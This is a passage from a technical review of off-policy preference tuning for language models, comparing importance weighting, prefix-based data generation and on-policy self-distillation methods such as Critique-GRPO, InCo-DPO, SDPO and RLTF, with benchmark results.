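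*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) takes a more limited approach, multiplying losses like DPO's by a clipped ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. This suits data sampled from the reference model. On searched pairs, every weight starts at 1, however much the search has changed the answer's frequency, so the method corrects only for how the policy has changed since the round began.

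The current policy may also be the wrong target. Importance weights matter most when the model is misspecified and can't avoid some errors, and those errors should be small on the answers that the *trained* policy will give. Suppose the search produces an answer with probability 10%, the current policy gives it with probability one in a million, and training should raise that to 50%. The answer's weight should then be $0.5/0.1=5$, rather than the $10^{-5}$ computed from the current policy. Nobody knows the final policy in advance, but weighting towards the current one can lower a weight that should be raised.

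### Giving unlikely tokens more influence

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, deliberately favour unlikely tokens. Their method, Critique-GRPO, adds refinement to GRPO. When all of the policy's solutions to a problem are wrong, the policy reads critiques of them and writes revisions. Training then uses the original solutions and a selection of the revisions, with a preference for correct ones. For each token in a revision, the usual ratio gives way to

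$$\frac{\pi}{\pi+\gamma},\qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's probability for the token without the critique. Since $\gamma$ is a fixed number and not the reviser's probability, the expression isn't a density ratio and doesn't correct the mismatch.

The gradient of the ratio is the gradient of $\log\pi$ multiplied by $\gamma\pi/(\pi+\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.1$, this multiplier is 0.09 for a token with a probability of 90%, 0.25 at 10% and 0.01 at 0.1%. If $\pi$ alone replaced the ratio, the multipliers would be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.001. The shaping therefore moves influence from likely tokens mostly to moderately unlikely ones. Tokens that the policy would almost never write still have little effect.

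On Qwen2.5-7B, Critique-GRPO averaged 47.1% accuracy over eight reasoning benchmarks, compared with 42.7% for the better of two GRPO variants. On Qwen3-8B, it raised average accuracy from 64.5% to 68.3%. GPT-4o wrote the critiques for Qwen2.5-7B, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reweighting. Qwen3-8B did almost as well, at 68.1%, when it critiqued its own solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also added the changes one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the KL penalty raised the average from 41.2% to 42.7%, adding refinement raised it to 43.3%, and selecting better revisions raised it to 44.0%. The shaping function then added 3.1 points, the largest single gain. About 70% of that gain came from one test, AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 45.0% to 62.5%. That test has only 40 questions, so the difference is seven questions. On another test, Minerva, accuracy fell by 4.2 points.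 The trial is reasonable evidence for not shrinking unlikely tokens, but only weak evidence for this particular formula.

### Whether weights last in large networks

In a flexible network, the effect of weights may also fade as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after many passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. The same happened with BERT, a language model, when it was fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases.

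Weights stop mattering once a model can fit every training example, just like the pair counts in the three-answer example. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of how their effect fades under gradient descent.

DPO has the same property, because its loss keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward between two answers widens. If a model could fit each pair separately, the gap for a pair with weight $w$ would eventually grow as $\log(wt)$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. Multiplying the weight by 256 would add only 5.5 to a gap that grows without limit.

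Preference tuning usually stops after a few passes, so weights can still affect the result by changing how quickly the model learns each pair. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that weights can influence how well a network generalises when training length is limited. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. But the size of that effect then depended on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the ratio between the two distributions.

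### Clipping matters more than the ratios

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, separately tested the two parts of GRPO's correction, importance ratios and clipping. Clipping limits a token's weight and also drops the token from the update once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. When they removed the ratios but kept this rule for dropping tokens, performance on school mathematics was nearly identical. Training collapsed when they removed both. Widening the clipping limits from 0.2 on each side to 0.6 below and 2.0 above sped up training without making it unstable, except when all the data came from the initial policy.

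These experiments used answers from earlier versions of the policy, so most of the ratios were probably close to 1. Answers found by search can have ratios much further from 1.

An example from Yao and colleagues also shows that weights can matter. Three answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the source produces them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. Without weights, the update pushes the second-best answer up three times as hard as the best one because the source produces it so often, and training settles on the second-best answer. If the policy starts with equal probabilities for all three answers, exact weights would make the push on the best answer twice as strong as on the second-best. A search that returned the best answer half the time would also fix the problem without weights.

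### Token ratios and the missing prefix

In the pen example, a revision starts by saying that the price is per pack, a sentence the policy would write on its own about once in 200 attempts. After that sentence, the policy and the reviser are about equally likely to continue with "5 packs", so the ratio for those tokens is close to 1. A token-level correction therefore leaves them at full weight, even though the policy rarely reaches that point.

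Cai and colleagues derive the missing part. The exact weight for token $t$ is the product of the ratios for all tokens up to and including it:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{q(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

GRPO keeps only the last factor. In the example, including the missing factors would reduce the weight on "5 packs" to about 0.005. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) likewise argues that token ratios are an inaccurate approximation and make training unstable when the data are far off-policy.

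When Cai and colleagues used the full product of the ratios, training became highly unstable, and discarding extreme values didn't prevent an eventual collapse. Training became stable when they used the geometric mean of the ratios (the $t$-th root of the product) and tightened the clipping limits as the answer grew longer. With this method, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 41.0% on four mathematics contests, compared with 27.7% with GRPO. On four coding benchmarks, it averaged 58.6% with this method and 52.4% with GRPO.

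Correcting for the prefix probably did not cause most of this gain. RIPO, which uses token ratios but adapts the clipping limits to each token's probability, reached 40.5% in mathematics and 57.2% in coding. The geometric mean is also a very weak correction. If the ratios for the first 20 tokens multiply to 0.005 and every later ratio is 1, the exact weight stays at 0.005 for the rest of the answer, while the geometric mean is 0.77 after 20 tokens and 0.97 after 200.

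## Trials of methods that return training to the policy's own answers

Reweighting keeps the searched answers and changes only how much each one counts. Other remedies make the searched answers more likely under the policy before preference tuning starts, or train on answers sampled from the policy. HyPO, discussed earlier, uses newly sampled policy answers only to compute the KL penalty.

### Imitating the revisions before DPO

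PACE and SPAR apply DPO directly to revised answers. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, add a step of supervised training first and call the method OPA-DPO, for on-policy alignment. LLaVA-1.5 answered 4,800 prompts about images. GPT-4V, which also saw a reference answer, corrected the sentences that contained invented details, changing as little as possible. They then trained LLaVA for two passes to imitate the revisions and the reference answers. They used the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference model for four passes of DPO, with LLaVA's original answers as the rejected ones.

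To test whether DPO needs a supervised step first, Yang and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of 200 heavily revised answers. DPO alone left them almost unchanged, while the full method clearly raised them. On these answers, DPO alone moved the 7B model 0.039 nats per token from where it started. The supervised step moved it 0.276 nats, and the DPO stage that followed shifted it by 0.025. So DPO moved the model no further after the supervised step than it did alone, and the model learned the revisions almost entirely by imitation.

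Yang and colleagues say the KL penalty makes very unlikely answers impossible to learn. But that penalty is finite, as explained earlier, and a better explanation is that DPO gives a pair less weight as training separates its two answers. Imitation has no such weight, and making the imitating model the new reference model resets the weight to 50%. The settings also matter, because DPO took about eight times as many updates as the supervised step but at a twentieth of the peak learning rate.

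The table shows how often answers contained an invented detail on two benchmarks, AMBER and Object HalBench.

| Training | AMBER, 7B | AMBER, 13B | Object HalBench, 7B | Object HalBench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% | 55.7% | 51.0% |
| Supervised step only | 23.2% | 21.4% | 28.0% | 31.3% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% | 23.0% | 32.7% |
| Both | 11.6% | 12.8% | 13.0% | 16.3% |

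Combining the supervised step with DPO clearly works best, but DPO alone also taught the models a good deal, even though the revised answers hardly became more likely. If DPO could learn little without the supervised step, the combination should gain much more than the sum of the separate gains. This is true only of the 13B model on AMBER, where the separate gains add up to 14.7 points and the combination gains 19.0. For the 7B model on AMBER, they add up to 23.6 points and the combination gains 23.1. On Object HalBench, the combination gains less than the sum for both models. DPO alone may have worked by making the original mistakes less likely, or through two extra losses that Yang and colleagues use: one compares the real image with a partly masked copy, and the other stops the chosen answers from losing probability.

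The trained models also mention fewer of the objects in an image. For the 7B model, the share mentioned fell from 51.6% to 47.9%. The drop comes from DPO, which lowered the share with or without the supervised step. The supervised step alone raised it to 52.8%.

The step has other drawbacks. It needs corrections from a stronger model, and Yang and colleagues show an example where GPT-4V's feedback contains invented details. It also weakens the KL penalty in the DPO stage, which no longer includes the distance the model moved during imitation. Imitation can also do harm when a revision relies on information the policy won't have, as may have happened when Llama imitated PACE's corrections. Image descriptions are safer to imitate because the model also receives the image.

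Yang and colleagues call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold, but under the strict definition the revisions are still off-policy. The supervised step reduces the answer and prefix mismatches by moving the policy towards the data, but the information mismatch remains.

### Letting the policy finish another model's opening

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes the training data and leaves DPO itself unchanged. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, writes the first 2, 4 or 8 tokens of an answer, and the policy writes the rest. A reward model scores five such answers per prompt, and the best and worst form the preference pair.

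Having the policy write everything after a short opening limits the answer mismatch, however long the answer is. If the policy would write each token of a four-token opening with probability 0.2, it would write the whole opening with probability 0.0016. The rest comes from the policy, so the density ratio of the whole answer is at most 625, which is a log ratio of 6.4 nats. The ratio has no such limit when another model writes the entire answer. There is also no information mismatch, because the policy sees only the prompt and the opening.

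Wang and colleagues compared four sources of preference pairs for Gemma-2-9B, using the per-token weight from WPO to measure how likely the answers are under the policy. The last two columns give win rates on two chat benchmarks after DPO. Gemma scored 47.9% and 41.1% before training.

| Who wrote the answers | Average reward | Per-token weight | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
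| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen for the opening, then Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |
| Gemma, rewriting Qwen's answer | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% | 56.9% |

Borrowing a few tokens from Qwen's answers gave most of their reward with almost no loss of likelihood. In one example, the policy declined to describe a specific event, but told a detailed story when its answer opened with "A few years ago". The reward model scored the story higher, even though the story may not be true.

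Part of the apparent closeness comes from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. Wang and colleagues sampled continuations at 0.6 and Gemma's own answers at 0.8. When they sampled both at 0.8, the weight fell to 0.86 and the AlpacaEval score to 70.6%, so the lead over Gemma's own answers shrank from 3.5 points to 2.2. They also tuned the learning rate and prefix length for InCo-DPO, whereas the runs on Gemma's own answers used settings recommended in earlier work. InCo-DPO still led in other tests, by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B and by 5.0 and 7.3 points for Gemma on two other sets of prompts.

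DPO may also fail to teach the policy to write the opening. When both answers in a pair start with the same words, the log-probability of those words cancels from the loss, so the policy learns how to continue the opening but still seldom writes it.

Replacing DPO with WPO improved results much more for the rewritten answers. Their AlpacaEval score rose from 68.4% to 75.7%, above the 73.1% for continuations with WPO, although continuations still scored higher on Arena-Hard. This fits the earlier suggestion that WPO helps mainly when the rejected answers are unlikely under the policy, since the policy wrote both answers in each pair while reading another model's answer.

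### Searching from prefixes that the policy reaches

InCo-DPO has another model write the prefix and the policy continue. To correct prefix mismatch, the policy would instead write the prefix, and something better would supply the next step. The standard method for this in robotics is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. The learner first imitates an expert's demonstrations. It then acts on its own, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The learner retrains on these labels and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats.

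Training a policy on its own prefixes helps more as answers get longer. Suppose a policy that imitates expert answers makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps as long as its prefix looks like an expert's. After its first mistake, the prefix no longer resembles its training data, and in the worst case the policy gets every later step wrong. Over $T$ steps with error rate $\epsilon$, the expected number of wrong steps is then about $\epsilon T^2/2$. The exact formula gives about 19 wrong steps in 200 and 71 in 400. If the policy has also trained on its own prefixes and keeps the 0.1% rate everywhere, the expected number is $\epsilon T$, or 0.2 and 0.4 for the same lengths.

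The error grows linearly only if mistakes can be repaired. DAgger's bound has the form $u\,T\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong step can add to the total error. If one wrong step ruins everything after it whatever the expert does, $u$ is about $T$ and the error again grows quadratically. A writer can usually recover from a mistake in a text by noticing it and saying so, but the policy learns to do this only if the data include corrections that follow its own mistakes. The bound also assumes that one policy can learn all the expert's labels, including those for unusual situations.

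Expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues applied to Hex, uses search as the expert. This expert improves each round, whereas DAgger's bound assumes a fixed expert.

The same idea would work with preference pairs. The policy writes an answer, the program cuts it at a random point, and a search from there supplies a good and a bad continuation. If the cut falls after "Each pen costs 4 euros, so", the good continuation might be "wait, that is the price of a pack". The tree-search trials described earlier didn't test this, because they all started from the prompt and concentrated on promising prefixes. The closest evidence is the Atari experiment in which Guo and colleagues let the network play while the planner supplied the moves for it to learn.

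### Self-distillation on the policy's own answers

OPA-DPO and InCo-DPO are still preference tuning, as search from the policy's own prefixes would be, because all of them train on pairs. On-policy self-distillation replaces the pairwise loss. It can be seen as DAgger with the policy as its own expert. The policy, here called the student, answers the prompt $x$. The same network then reads some extra material $c$, such as an error message or a solution, and in this role it is called the teacher. The teacher writes nothing. It only computes what probabilities it would give to the next token at each point of the student's answer, and training pulls the student towards them:

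$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t D\Big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t}),\;\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the teacher, which is held fixed when computing the gradient, and $D$ is a divergence. In forward KL, $D=\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi)$, and in reverse KL, $D=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi)$.

The table shows one update of size 1 to the student's logits in the earlier pens problem, after the student has written "30 pens cost". The teacher's input includes the fact that the price is per pack.

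| Next token | Student | Teacher | Student after a forward-KL step | Student after a reverse-KL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 70% | 10% | 50.8% | 55.4% |
| 24 | 20% | 10% | 23.9% | 28.0% |
| 20 (correct) | 9% | 79% | 24.0% | 15.3% |
| 180 | 1% | 1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

With forward KL, each logit moves by the teacher's probability minus the student's, so the logit of 20 rises by 0.70 and the logit of 120 falls by 0.60. With reverse KL, the movement is also multiplied by the student's probability for the token. If the student gave 20 a probability of only 0.1%, forward KL would still raise its logit by 0.79, but reverse KL would raise it by less than 0.01.

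Unlike DPO, self-distillation shows the policy what should replace 120, at a point the policy reaches. This removes the prefix mismatch, and training doesn't have to make any searched text more likely word for word. The information mismatch remains because the teacher's probabilities depend on $c$.

### Results with feedback and with full solutions

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called SDPO. The teacher's context contains the output of a failed program and, if the student solved the same problem in another attempt, that solution too. The two attempts could form a preference pair, but SDPO uses the good answer only as context for the teacher, and the student never trains on its wording.

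One example asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The student's function included n, and the feedback was to leave it out. Nearly all the disagreement between teacher and student was on the few tokens that set the upper end of the range.

On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Hübotter and colleagues also had the initial teacher write answers and trained the student to imitate the successful ones, which gave 42.7%. Comparing this result with SDPO's is the closest test of the effect of searched data, because the same model received the same kind of feedback in both cases. The difference is that SDPO trained the student on the teacher's judgements of the student's own answers instead of on answers the teacher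 wrote.

SDPO's lead of 6.1 points can't all be credited to the prefixes, because SDPO also learned from failures as well as successes, and from full probability distributions instead of single tokens. The lead didn't come from an improving teacher, since SDPO's best score with a frozen teacher was also 48.8%.

Hübotter and colleagues also tested tasks that grade answers only as right or wrong, where the extra material given to the teacher is a successful attempt. Across five science and tool-use tasks and two models, SDPO averaged about 70% after five hours of training and GRPO about 67%. SDPO scored higher than GRPO in seven of the ten comparisons, and one of them, chemistry with Olmo3-7B, accounts for most of the average gap. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO, probably because a weak model makes poor use of feedback.

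In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) present OPSD, a method in which the teacher reads a complete reference solution. They first published it in January 2026. According to the release notes, they corrected errors in their prompt template and training code in March and reran the experiments. The table gives the new average scores on three mathematics contests.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
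|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| Imitating the solutions | 35.8% | 58.6% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, best checkpoints | 37.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| OPSD, after 100 steps | 42.5% | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| OPSD, best checkpoints | 43.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that OPSD matches or exceeds GRPO. On the two larger models, this depends on picking the best checkpoint. With a fixed stopping point, OPSD scores slightly below GRPO's best. OPSD clearly outperforms GRPO only on the smallest model. It takes much less compute, because it used one answer of 1,024 tokens per problem where GRPO used eight of up to 16,000.

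The solutions were useful for the teacher to read, but training the models to imitate them lowered accuracy at every model size. Zhao and colleagues attribute this drop to the solutions' brevity, which taught the models to reason less before answering. The cause may therefore be the solutions' style more than the prefixes.

### What the student cannot reproduce

The teacher is better only because it has extra information, which the student can't always infer from the prompt. Suppose the prompt about pens leaves out the pack size. Half the reference solutions assume packs of 6 and get 20 euros, and half assume packs of 10 and get 12 euros. A teacher given one of these solutions assigns a probability of 94.9% to that solution's answer, 0.1% to the other answer, and 5% to a question about the pack size.

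With forward KL, the student's optimum is the average of the teachers' probabilities. It answers 20 in 47.5% of cases and 12 in 47.5%, and asks in only 5%. More training can't reduce the loss below 0.65 nats. With reverse KL, the optimum is proportional to the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. The student then asks 45% of the time, because both teachers give the question some probability, while each gives the other's number almost none. So although forward KL is better for teaching unlikely tokens, it also trains the student to guess more often.

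In mathematics the prompt normally determines the result, but the same problem arises when the teacher would state the result before the student can compute it. Forward KL still worked better for Zhao and colleagues. After 100 steps, Qwen3-1.7B's score on one contest rose from 36.7% to 41.1% with forward KL and fell to 35.0% with reverse KL.

Zhao and colleagues found that connecting words could differ more between teacher and student than numbers and operators did, so style rather than correctness dominated the training signal. They capped each token's contribution, which prevented training from collapsing on the smallest model.

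Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's signal is a biased estimate of what would raise the reward. GRPO's signal is unbiased but much noisier. Mixing the two helped their weakest model and slightly hurt the stronger ones. The bias can also compound if the teacher changes with the student. When the teacher was always the latest student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 49.3% with a teacher that slowly followed the student, and 50.6% with one held close to the initial model.

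*One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review from August 2026, likewise traces the bias to the teacher's extra information. It identifies collapse, a progressive narrowing of the model's reasoning paths, as the field's dominant failure. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. In one chemistry problem, GRPO's model wrote 5,549 tokens, used the word "Wait" 25 times and got the wrong answer, while SDPO's model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues regard the shorter answers as more efficient reasoning, and their accuracy figures support this view. But a teacher that has seen a solution has little need to explore or backtrack, so a student trained to imitate it may explore too little on problems harder than those in training.

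### How the form of the feedback matters

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, kept the student (Qwen3-1.7B) and the loss fixed and changed only the teacher's input. The teacher received either a reference solution or a critique by QwQ-32B, a larger model that received both the reference solution and the student's attempt. The critic copied the student's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step, and continued from there in the student's notation. The student wrote 12 answers to each test problem.

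| Training | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct | At least one of 12 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Teacher reads the solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Teacher reads the critique | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Training with a teacher given the critique scored 16.1 points higher in average accuracy than GRPO and 5.3 points higher than training with a teacher given the reference solution. A token-by-token comparison showed why. When the student had solved a problem correctly in its own way, a teacher given a different solution disagreed with it at almost every token. A teacher given the critique agreed with the correct steps and disagreed strongly just after the mistake.

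The critic's wording affected how well the teacher judged steps. If the critic said a step was correct but didn't repeat it, the teacher again drifted towards other phrasings and marked down good steps. If the critic quoted a wrong step before correcting it, the teacher tended to copy the quotation and so endorsed the mistake. Hübotter and colleagues had seen a similar problem when their teacher also read the student's failed attempt. The student's final accuracy was then 44.5%, compared with 48.3% when the teacher didn't read the attempt.

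The 5.3-point lead is uncertain. The test had only 30 problems, so the difference in the last column is a single problem, and Kara and Ersoy used those same problems to choose the best checkpoint for each measure. They also selected problems that the student seldom solved and the critic could solve, which favors this method. The lead over GRPO is much larger, but the method had help from a 32-billion-parameter critic.

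*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) finds a smaller difference between critiques and solutions. Adding a teacher that reads critiques to GRPO raised accuracy on problems outside the training range by 5.5 points, and adding one that reads solutions raised it by 5.8. Accuracy was 56.7% with the solution alone and 60.6% with both. The critique applied only to wrong answers, and only to the sentence it quoted and the next 50 tokens. When the student wrote the critiques itself, rather than a stronger model writing them, accuracy was still 59.3%, so most of the gain from adding critiques didn't depend on an outside critic.

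### Training directly on the second attempt

Reinforcement learning from text feedback, or RLTF, keeps the revisions as training text. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, let the policy make a first attempt $y_0$, show it a critique $f$, and let it write a second attempt $y_1$. They then train the policy to give the second attempt in reply to the original prompt, with the gradient

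$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_0,f)}\Big[\big(R(y_1)-b_0\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts. If 20% of first attempts succeed, a correct revision gets a weight of 0.8 and a wrong one −0.2.

Using the first attempts as the baseline matters because good feedback makes nearly all revisions correct. GRPO would instead compare the revisions with each other. If each revision succeeds 95% of the time, all 8 in a group succeed in 66% of cases, and GRPO then gives them all zero weight, however badly the policy does without feedback.

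RLTF leaves all three mismatches in place. An importance weight would correct for them on average, but Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and produced better final results without one. They report that RLTF beat GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns improved the second attempts but hardly changed the first ones.

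These results show that a policy can learn from revised text without first returning to its own answers, if training weights the revisions sensibly. Imitating only the correct revisions did worse than the version with a baseline. The method that scored 42.7% against SDPO's 48.8% is close to this unweighted imitation, so a weighted version might have narrowed SDPO's lead.

RLTF isn't pairwise preference tuning, since it scores each revision separately without comparing it with the draft. Song and colleagues also propose a variant in which the policy learns to predict the critique of its own first attempt instead of imitating revisions, so the text it learns from follows an answer it wrote. After training, the policy can also critique its own drafts when no outside feedback is available.
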